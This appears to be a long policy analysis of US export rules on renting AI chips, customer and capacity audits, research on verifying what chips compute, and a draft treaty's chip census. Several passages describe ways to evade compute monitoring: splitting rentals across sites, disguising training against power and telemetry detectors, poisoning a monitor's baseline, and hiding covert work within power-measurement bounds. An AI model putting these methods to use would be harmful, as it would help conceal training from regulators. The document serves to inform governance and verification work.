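To identify that Singapore company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, an operator has to trace shareholdings through each parent company, often across several countries. Nominee shareholders, who hold shares in their own name for somebody else, can hide the real owner, and many company registers don't verify what people file. The check is also more intrusive, since private investors may have to give their names to a cloud company that could pass them to the US government.

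Even with perfect ownership records, the rule could miss companies that still do most of their work in China, because it depends largely on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. Founders could leave Beijing, set up a new company in Singapore and keep most of their old engineers in China. If the new company had no Chinese parent, its rentals might fall outside the rule. That could be the right result if the business had really moved, but the paperwork would look much the same if it had changed only its official headquarters.

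### Checking what the customer rents

An operator can also compare a customer's stated plans with its line of business. Renting one B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour in November 2026, according to an index quoted by The Business Times. At that price, renting 1,000 of them for a year costs about $63 million. If a furniture importer with 20 employees rents that many, the operator should ask where the money is coming from.

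This comparison works well against crude front companies but much worse against genuine technology companies. Alibaba runs online shops and also develops large language models. It could truthfully describe itself as a retailer, say that it needed 1,000 chips for product recommendations and claim the exemption. The same chips could train a language model overnight. To rule that out, someone would have to inspect what the chips are running, which is technically harder and threatens trade secrets. Asking a company to describe how it uses the chips is less intrusive, though it may not want a cloud provider to know about an unannounced product.

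Audits of capacity start from records that data centres already keep. Scheduling records show which chips are assigned to each account, and billing records show the hours charged. An auditor can compare these records with the number of chips in the building.

A data centre with 5,000 H100s can supply about 3.65 million chip-hours in an average month of 730 hours. If its bills account for 2.8 million and its maintenance logs show another 250,000 lost to idle time and repairs, 600,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. That equals about 820 chips running all month, enough to exceed the limit if an undisclosed Chinese customer used them. The operator would have to explain the gap, which might have a good explanation, such as its own research or a free trial for a university.

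The audit is fairly intrusive for the operator, which must open its accounts. It is less intrusive for customers, because it shows how many chips they used and when, but not what they ran. The audit also depends on the operator keeping complete records. An operator that wanted to help a customer hide its use could bill the hours to an invented company, and the totals would still balance. Electricity readings could confirm that the chips were busy, but not who was using them.

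A customer could also split its rentals among several data centres. Suppose a Chinese company used six intermediaries, each renting 700 H100s from a different, unconnected data centre. Every site would be under the limit, but the company would have 4,200 chips. Training one large model across the sites would be awkward, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and long-distance links are slow. Answering users' questions or generating training data would be much easier, since each site could work separately. Only somebody who could compare customer records from all six data centres would have a good chance of noticing the arrangement, and competing cloud companies don't normally share those records.

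The operator that does the checking also depends on the customer's money, and a single Chinese customer might fill most of a building. CSET's case for having an independent body run location checks therefore applies at least as strongly here. Independent auditors would need access to contracts, shareholder records and billing data as well as the server room. BIS would have to decide whether it wanted all of those records or only the auditors' findings.

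### The first weeks under the rule

The best evidence of an early effect comes from Chinese developers. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases and expects that to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people who spoke to Reuters for the report in The Business Times. That had not happened, and Moonshot could still find a data centre that obtains a licence or use smaller amounts of computing power from several.

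Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. It missed that date partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. One of Reuters' sources said the new restrictions could push the release from the end of 2026 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The restrictions had been in force for only a week at that point, so they can't have caused the earlier delay.

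Developers can also adapt by getting more out of smaller models. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model based on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If this claim holds up in use, a shortage of rented chips may slow Chinese companies less than their own plans suggest.

Rental prices fell, as one would expect, with a B300 at $7.19, 7 percent below the $7.72 charged at the end of October. Data centres in Asia were also approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. But prices for computing power also change when new chips arrive or other customers cut back, and a few weeks of data aren't enough to separate those causes. Operators with Chinese customers have until February to get a licence, so most of the effect on existing contracts is probably still to come.

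### Objections and replies

Cloud companies can fairly object that the rule makes them responsible for facts they cannot easily discover. Their liability depends on "knowledge", which protects an honest operator whose customer lies well. But an operator can't ignore warning signs, and it may not learn until an investigation which ones BIS thinks it should have noticed. A published list of sufficient checks would help operators and give BIS a clearer case against those that skipped them.

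Under the limit, an operator with several sites must decide whether they are linked, and may have to keep its Chinese customers on separate systems. Morrison Foerster identifies the size of the limit and the method of adding up sites as key subjects for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027. A higher limit would exempt many small rentals, but it would also let a customer rent more from each data centre before anyone had to apply for a licence.

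BIS made some of these arguments itself when it dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. It complained of unnecessary burdens on industry and of diplomatic tension with countries that the rule had given "second-tier" status, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance*. The November rule is narrower, since it adds destination-based licences for five countries instead of most of the world. That may not reassure Malaysia or Thailand, because being on a short list of suspect countries is arguably more insulting than being on a long one.

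BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, more licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls. A Malaysian official could object that a Malaysian company renting out a server in Malaysia is Malaysia's business. The US government's answer is that the chips depend on American technology and that buyers accept conditions when they buy them. That answer is convincing for new purchases, but less so for a company that bought its chips in 2024, when BIS's published position was that its rules did not cover renting.

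The two governments most involved have publicly stressed cooperation. Tang reported that Commerce Department agents carried out on-site checks of Megaspeed with Singapore police in June 2025, four months after Singapore opened its own investigation. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, that the country welcomed data centres but would "not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". Malaysia has since planned to alert its data centres to companies on American blacklists. That would help operators spot listed companies that use their own names, but operators would still have to work out whom a firm like Speedmatrix was serving.

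## Proposals to verify what chips computed

A regulator who knows how many chips an owner has, and where they are, can calculate the most they could have computed, but not what they computed. Researchers measure computation in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so in 90 days 10,000 H100s would perform

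10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about three times the European Union's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It could have trained one large model, or 300 experimental models of about 10²³ FLOP each, all far below the threshold. The chips might also have trained nothing and only run an existing model to answer users. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion FLOP to produce one token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word, so the same computation could have produced about 150 trillion tokens of answers.

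The 40 percent is an assumption about how efficiently the owner runs the chips. At full speed the total would be 7.8 × 10²⁵, and with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast, it would be about 1.6 × 10²⁶. A regulator who suspects the owner of cheating should use the highest figure.

A ceiling is most useful for ruling out large training runs. At 40 percent of peak speed, for example, 100 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. But Scher and Thiergart warn that new methods of distributed training could let several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each work on one model, so the regulator would have to add up the ceilings for every site that might be cooperating. A ceiling also doesn't help with small jobs, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptionally large amounts of computing power.

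Inspectors could check some rules by counting chips, without knowing what the chips were running. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a classification of ways to enforce AI treaties, notes that a threshold can apply to processing speed instead of total FLOP. According to Ansari, a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used a speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, along with a networking requirement, to define the clusters that cloud companies had to report. The 10,000 H100s would reach a tenth of that speed. But a limit on processing speed would restrict a hospital's cluster as much as a weapons laboratory's.

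### Why training is hard to recognise

Training repeats three steps. The model processes some data (the forward pass), the chips calculate how each parameter contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and then they adjust the parameters (the update). Serving users takes only the forward pass. Most of the work in both is the same kind of multiplication, so a count of operations doesn't distinguish training from serving users.

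The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as just processing it. The regulator could use that ratio to identify training if it knew how much text the chips had processed, but usually only the owner knows that.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update made training stand out more than anything else did. Serving users involves no such update. During an update the chip probably spends much of its time moving data to and from memory, so its power use briefly drops.

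Detecting that chips were used for training doesn't show what the model is for. Online shops train recommendation systems too, so a test that detected training would not show whether a Chinese customer in Malaysia qualified for the exemption in BIS's November rule. A regulator would need information about the data or the finished model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in two. An inspector must check that the jobs an owner declares happened as described, and that the same chips did no other work. Most methods are much better at one of these tasks than the other. Chips that the owner never declared are a separate problem.

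| Method | What it observes | What the regulator must trust | Works on existing chips? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip logs matched to training records | Copies of the model left in a chip's memory | The firmware that saves the copies | Only those with suitable security features | Design |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared training steps give the declared result | The computer that repeats them | Yes | Tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters |
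| Counters on the chip | Operations, power, temperature and memory use | That the owner cannot alter the readings | Yes, but the owner can forge the readings | Tested on nine Nvidia models |
| External power sensors | Electricity drawn by a chip or a building | The sensor and its wiring | Yes | Tests on single chips; simulations of data centres |
| Network taps and limits | Data entering or leaving a group of chips | The physical security of the site | Yes | Designs using mostly existing parts |
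| Monitoring processor | Instructions and data going to and from a chip | The processor and its sealed enclosure | Possibly, by opening each server | Needs research and development |

### Shavit's training records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early scheme for the whole problem, and much of the later work develops parts of it. It relies on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which the chips must hold in memory while they work. The scheme has four steps:

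1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory.
2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose a random sample of chips and read their saved fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the owner produces the matching training record. The owner and the inspectors then re-run parts of the training to check that it would have led to those weights.

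A fingerprint with no matching record would point to an undeclared run. The fingerprints come from the chips, so the owner can't hide a run just by leaving it out of the records. But the scheme fails if the owner can replace the firmware with a version that skips some of the snapshots.

Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to retrofit or even find them. An owner could use these chips for an unmonitored run, so the scheme could reliably catch only runs too large for that number of chips. Far more such chips exist now than in 2023.

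### Re-running part of the training

Repeating an entire training run would take as much computation as the original, so researchers have concentrated on spot checks. *SciCheck* (2026) describes one in detail. The trainer divides the run into short segments and saves the weights at the end of each one. After each pass through the data, the trainer publishes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone later altered the saved weights. A random number generated only after the hash is published determines which segments to check. The checker loads the starting weights for each chosen segment, repeats the steps on the recorded data and compares the result with the recorded end weights.

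The two results rarely match exactly, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change how chips round them. *SciCheck* therefore compares the size of the mismatch with the distance the weights moved during the segment. The mismatch should be small if the segment was reported honestly, and large if the weights were invented or the training used different data.

As with chip returns, about 60 random checks are usually enough to expose a run in which 5 percent of the segments are false. The computing required is manageable, since re-running 1 percent of the 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example would take 100 H100s about 90 days.

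In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a similar idea on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their software compresses the weights into a small fingerprint at every update, adds the fingerprint to a signed record and replays a random sample of training steps. On the 2-billion-parameter model, this increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent.

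These are good results, but the 750-billion-parameter model behind Z.AI's latest release is about 375 times as large. Liu and Sharma also designed the system to let researchers trust one another's published results. The system's fast version assumes that the trainer can't take apart the disguised program that signs the record. A university laboratory may be unable to do that, but a government could put far more effort into it.

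A cryptographic proof could in principle replace the re-running. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving each update of a 750-billion-parameter model would take about 21 hours.

Re-running a declared job shows that it happened but does not reveal a secret job on the same chips, so the owner must also account for the rest of the chips' time. In the example, 10,000 chips have 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If verified jobs account for 95 percent of those hours, the remaining 1.1 million could produce about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed, well short of the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same speed, the owner would have to account for only about 68 percent of the hours to rule out a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

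The owner could cheat by exaggerating how long the declared work took. If a job ran at 40 percent of peak speed but the owner reported 20 percent, half of the declared hours would be free for something else. To catch this, an inspector would need to know how fast the job should have run, and Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate as an unsolved problem. They also want tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

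### Counters on the chip

According to Ansari, the H100 already counts its own arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. These counts could show how much a chip has computed. But Nvidia built the counters to find software faults, and an owner who controls the software can send a regulator any number. Ansari considers the counters the cheapest basis for metering and the weakest against a dishonest owner.

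One proposal for future chips would spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit would hold an allowance that falls as the chip computes. The circuits would have fewer than 40,000 transistors each, so together they would take up at most half a percent of a chip like the H100. They would also work as an off switch, since the chip would need a new allowance to continue when the old one ran out. Nobody could add them to a chip that already exists.

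In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They took nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200. Their software identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy without access to the model or its data.

The researchers then spent five rounds trying to defeat the detection software. Their 20 families of tricks included mixing training with ordinary answers to users and imitating cryptocurrency mining. In the last round, the attacker had a copy of the software and paused training whenever the copy flagged activity as suspicious. These attacks escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. After the researchers retrained the software on similar attacks, it caught 43 to 87 percent of new ones. Training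 spread across several chips was much harder to hide, and the final version caught at least 99.6 percent of it. The multi-chip result matters more for regulation because large models need many chips.

False alarms could be a bigger practical problem than missed training. The software wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the half-minute samples that contained no training. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips, all used only to serve users, would produce about 300 false flags every 30 seconds. The rate should be lower for familiar workloads, and a regulator could wait for repeated flags before acting. But an unusual job that involves no training might still be flagged repeatedly.

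All these results assume the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say that a dishonest owner could replay old readings from permitted work, unless the chip signed them in a way the owner couldn't forge. A cloud company watching its own customers can trust the readings more, because the customers don't control the underlying machine. An honest Malaysian data centre could therefore use this method now to check a tenant who claimed only to be running a finished model. BIS could not rely on the same readings from a data centre that was helping the tenant.

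### Power measured from outside

An inspector can measure a chip's power use by clamping a sensor around its power cable, without using the owner's software. In April 2026 Ansari knew of no published study that gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Researchers have since tested this kind of detection on single chips and in simulations of whole data centres.

#### One chip

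Gargiulo and Kulp put a current probe on one H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished between training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it caught at least 99 percent of the samples for three of the four. The fourth disguise adjusted only a small part of the model, in brief bursts between ordinary answers, and the software caught 48 to 88 percent of those samples, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 percent.

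Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained software to recognize only the owner's declared work and raise an alarm for anything else, so the inspector did not have to guess how a cheater might disguise training. The declared work was answering users with a small language model, or sitting idle. On the test day, the software caught all 188 complete episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

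The alarm shows only that the work was undeclared. When the chip ran undeclared test programs that had nothing to do with AI, the alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time. A data centre with hundreds of customers would have to record every kind of job it might run. Kimpson tested one chip running one model, with 168 million parameters.

The recordings could also be used to cheat. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half-hour of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor stopped detecting the hidden run that most resembled declared work. It raised no extra false alarms, so an inspector would have had no warning. An inspector would need to supervise the recordings and periodically test the monitor with known training, including some that is hard to distinguish from declared work.

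#### A whole data centre

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what one meter on the main supply could detect, since putting a probe on every chip would be a large job. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. Serving users doesn't produce this regular pattern, because requests arrive at random.

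In the simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The most successful disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle so much that the rhythm almost disappeared. It hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute samples, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small experiments, a trainer using this disguise needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to get an equally good model.

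These figures were not based on power readings from a real data centre. The method also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would trigger it.

#### How much work a power meter can miss

It is harder to work out from power alone how much a chip has computed, because some operations use far more energy than others. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured energy use on Nvidia A100s ranging from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. This 25-fold difference came mostly from the number format. Even with 16-bit numbers throughout, operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending largely on the values the chip was multiplying.

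A cheater can exploit this range. Suppose the owner declares some 16-bit work and runs it with the cheapest possible values. The inspector must allow for the most expensive values, so the owner can spend the difference on secret work. The owner can also save energy on the chip's idle power, which varied by about 41 watts. If *h* is the share of the chip's full capacity that the declared work needs, and the secret work uses cheap 8-bit operations at 0.51 picojoules each, then the secret work can be no more than

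(2.19 − 1.10)h / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 2.14h + 0.26

times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. The 0.26 comes from the idle power. The secret work must also fit into the time that is left. Since 8-bit operations run twice as fast, that limit is 2(1 − *h*).

More declared work lets a cheater disguise more energy use but leaves less time for secret work. The energy and time limits are equal, at 1.16, when *h* is 0.42. So in the worst case, a power meter can't rule out secret work equal to 116 percent of the most the chip could have done in the declared format. A real chip might not reach this upper bound, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 percent.

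If the H100s in the example behaved like these A100s, 41 percent of their full capacity would be about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as the whole declared total. A meter by itself is therefore a poor way to enforce a limit on training. When the inspector could also re-run the declared work and further restrict how the chips operated, the bound fell to 5.9 percent, which would be about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example, less than half of the European threshold.

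### Network taps and slow connections

An owner who trains a secret model normally wants to take it out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would record a hash of all data entering or leaving. The inspector would receive only the hashes, but could later choose some and ask the owner to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check whether the declared jobs produced it. By the paper's calculation, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an owner who had misreported one record in a thousand.

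The device would also remove ways for an owner to hide a message, such as in the exact timing of packets. It would not have to block every leak to keep a model from being smuggled out, because sending a three-terabyte model through a hidden channel that carries a kilobyte a second would take about 95 years. But if a secret job's useful result were a single page of text, the owner could send it through the same channel in a few seconds.

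Cankaya and colleagues proposed the device for existing data centres with 100,000 chips or more. They expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months, but had not built one. Someone would also have to watch the building for hidden cables, radio transmitters and people carrying out disks.

Scher and Thiergart favour the cruder method of slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 might have fast internal links but only a slow external one. The group could still serve users, because text answers are small. Training across many groups would be much harder, because they would have to keep exchanging corrections to the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each exchange could be 200 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes to send over a link of one gigabit per second. In a normal cluster, a whole training cycle takes about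 a second.

This would replace one large group of chips with many small ones, each able to do much less computation. A group of 128 H100s performs about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed, so it would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵. The inspector would have to check the cabling but not the owner's code. The method could probably use existing chips, with minor changes to existing equipment. Its main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, so a limit that works this year might be too loose in a few years.

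### A processor that monitors the chip

The most ambitious proposals put a second processor beside each AI chip to check the chip's work directly. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call this second processor a guarantee processor. It would sit with the chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip. For each job, it would issue a signed receipt describing what data the chip had processed and how. Other guarantee processors could combine thousands of receipts into one statement, for instance that a finished model had used less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

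A system like this could both check declared jobs and detect undeclared ones, which few of the other methods can do. It could also avoid counting work twice when several chips share a job. One unsolved problem is that an owner could do part of the computation elsewhere and bring in the results disguised as training data. The receipts would then be accurate but would understate the total computation.

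Both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor, and neither has much reason to trust one that the other made. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique could reliably rule out hidden tampering by a highly capable opponent during a chip's design or manufacture. For this reason, they designed their network device to work without a jointly trusted processor.

All of the chip's traffic would have to pass through the monitor, and the effect on speed is also unknown. Retrofitting the processor would again require opening every server, and Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to need redesigned hardware around the chip.

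### What owners won't show an inspector

Few companies would let an inspector read a chip's memory, although that would be the most direct way to find out what the chip is doing. The weights of a leading model can represent billions of dollars of work, and an inspector who copied them would have the finished product. Training data may include customers' private records, and the code may contain methods that competitors don't have. A government with military models would be even less willing to allow such an inspection.

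Re-running has the most serious confidentiality problem, because the checker needs the weights, the data and the code for each sampled segment. Hashes let the owner commit to a record without showing it, but the owner still has to reveal the chosen segments to a system that can run them. For a treaty, Scher and Thiergart suggest a small computing cluster that both sides have examined and guard together, as do Baker and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart admit that this is "a tall order".

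Another option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses one to let customers check training a company has done for them on a proprietary model. The protected area repeats recorded steps and compares the results, allowing for rounding differences. Recent Nvidia chips have such a feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt it is secure enough against a government with physical access to the hardware.

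Power sensors and chip counters seem much less intrusive because they never access the model or the data. Rahman and Tajdari describe their once-a-second readings as privacy-preserving, which seems fair. But a probe that takes ten million readings a second could reveal more about the model. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to work out the design of neural networks and, in some cases, their weights. An owner could reasonably insist on a slower sensor, or on software that reports only an alarm and then deletes the recording.

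Less detailed information also limits what an inspector can conclude. A power trace might show that a chip was training a model, but not whether the data included military documents or dangerous biology. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could eventually inspect the confidential material for the verifier and report only its main conclusion. Both sides would have to agree on the agent and be sure nobody had tampered with it.

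### The Chip Security Act's wording on workloads

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required the Commerce Department to assess further security mechanisms, including workload verification methods, after the first location requirement. The House's June 2026 version no longer names these methods, so only its general item on unauthorised use covers them.

Even the 2025 wording called only for a feasibility assessment of the methods and did not require any chip to report its work. The change may have made the bill easier for the chip industry to accept, because checking computation raises much stronger objections about trade secrets than timing a reply does. The drafters have not publicly explained the change.

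Removing the study is a loss because some export rules already depend on what chips compute. Avellar and Grunewald note that Americans may need a licence to help train an AI model if they know that the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for organisations based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. But they think BIS could introduce only two checks on use within about a year, comparisons with a customer's line of business and audits of how much capacity it rents, and neither examines the computation itself.

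A federal study could fund the missing tests, such as power measurements in a real data centre with thousands of chips and an owner who is trying to cheat. Published experiments on real chips have used at most eight at a time.

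## Finding untracked chips under a proposed AI treaty

Export rules affect a chip already abroad mainly when its owner moves it, sells it or wants to buy more. A treaty could instead require each government to find the chips in its territory, regardless of who sold them or when they arrived. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). MIRI is an American nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction.

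The draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, by limiting how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, because a hidden cluster can train the same model however many monitored chips exist elsewhere. The danger therefore doesn't fall just because old chips make up a smaller share of the world's computing power each year.

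### What the draft would require

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's systemic-risk threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To enforce these limits, it covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections or work together on a job. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be exempt, but three would not. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the 16-chip threshold is meant to exclude most household and personal use.

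MIRI later added a memory limit, so a cluster is also covered if its AI chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes in total. This makes a large difference for some chip models. By Nvidia's published specifications, ten H200s would exceed the limit, as would a single eight-chip B300 server. Fourteen H20s would also exceed it, although they have only about as much computing power as two H100s.

The owner of a covered cluster would have to declare it and house it in a monitored facility. The owner would still own the chips and could use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. But moving any chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from a new international body, the Coalition Technical Body. Broken chips would count as working until that body certified their destruction.

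Each government would have 120 days to find every covered cluster in its territory, move it into a declared facility if necessary, and submit a register of locations and serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. The Chip Security Act would probably exempt the Malaysian company with a roomful of H100s from 2024, but the treaty would cover it if Malaysia signed. The Malaysian government could require the company to register and send the police if the company refused.

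### How governments would carry out the census

Governments would start with the owners, who would have to report their clusters by law. They would check those reports against several years of sales records from chip designers, server builders and distributors, and could also interview the technicians who build and maintain data centres. Large sites could stay where they are, with added cameras and inspectors, but Scher and colleagues want clusters of fewer than about 1,000 H100-equivalents moved into shared facilities and used remotely by their owners.

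Some owners would have reasons not to report their chips, so the draft suggests paying for chips or subsidising electricity at the monitored sites. It also suggests buying broken chips cheaply so that nobody repairs them for secret use. To address the black market, it suggests watching repair shops and resellers, and having the police pose as buyers or sellers. It estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, a range that includes Epoch AI's middle estimate.

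The plan starts with the largest clusters, which are easiest to find and could break the rules fastest.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration | Usefulness of satellites and power data to other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Both very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Both very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Satellites somewhat useful |
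| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Neither |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Neither |

*Times from Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit numbers and chips running at half of their peak speed.*

The treaty text gives governments 120 days for all covered clusters, but the plan's schedule allows two years for the smallest. Two years seems more realistic. The authors think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult.

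New chips would be easier to track than chips already shipped, which factory monitoring would not find. The Coalition Technical Body would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

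### The advice to start early

Scher and Thiergart had advised governments to start tracking existing chips without waiting for a treaty. They suggested monitoring H100 resales more closely throughout 2025, requiring large computing companies to report where their AI data centres are, and offering tax incentives for universities and small firms to keep their chips in large shared facilities. They also advised against putting AI chips in sensitive military sites, where foreign inspectors would be least welcome.

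The advice was sound, because sales records are easiest to check while the distributor still exists and its staff remember the customer. Yet as of December 2026, the US government still has no register of existing chips. The Chip Security Act would allow one, but that register would leave out chips in the United States, which a treaty would also have to count.

### Chips made and chips found

A census can be tested with a simple balance:

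chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips found − chips destroyed

If factories have made 10 million chips and the records are wrong by 1 percent, 100,000 chips could be unaccounted for even if nobody has cheated. A clerk may have entered a batch twice, or a company may have thrown away failed chips without telling anyone. At the replacement rate reported earlier for A100s and H100s, 0.45 percent a year, companies would discard 45,000 of the 10 million chips annually, so one year of unrecorded disposals could explain almost half of the gap.

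The missing chips could also be in a secret data centre. If they were all H100s in one place, they would have 6,250 times the computing power that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored, and could reach the prohibited level of training in under three hours. To rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips by arithmetic alone, the records would have to be accurate to 0.1 percent. Ruling out the smallest H100 cluster the draft covers, which has 17 chips, would require an error of less than two in a million, and no chip census could achieve that.

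The actual figures leave a much larger gap. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be 5 percent of the total, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each, though there is no evidence that anyone has gathered them in one place.

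Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. The sites Epoch AI had identified at that stage held only 15 percent of the chips, though its database has grown since. Declarations would raise that share quickly, because five American companies own most of the chips and could hardly hide their main data centres.

A list of the missing chips' serial numbers would be much more informative than a total count. If 100,000 chips were missing, a few from each of thousands of buyers, the likely explanation would be poor record-keeping. If 60,000 of them had instead gone to three distributors that no longer existed, investigators could start with those distributors.

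A government could declare 50,000 chips at a monitored site but keep 10,000 of them somewhere else, and its reported total would still match the sales records exactly. Inspectors would therefore have to check the chips as well as the register. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that they catalogue each chip's identifier and compare it with the declared inventory.

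The production figures could also be wrong. American officials could compare Nvidia's records with those of its Taiwanese manufacturer, but for chips made in China they would start with Chinese records. Even an honest manufacturer can list the wrong customer in its records, as Huawei's alleged use of front companies to buy from TSMC suggests.

### Why large sites are hard to hide

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually sits outside the building. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that it finds large sites mainly by their cooling systems, and estimates their capacity from satellite images, permits and hardware specifications. At one Meta site in Utah, coloured streaks in a satellite image showed that many of the cooling fans were turning, and there were cars at the entrances. Epoch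 AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* puts the site's computing equipment at 133 megawatts, equivalent to 151,000 H100s.

Thermal images can show which equipment is in use. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a picture of a mine that shows distinct heat from the rooftop chillers and the transformers. But a cryptocurrency mine can look much like an AI data centre from above, so somebody would still have to go inside to tell which it is. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

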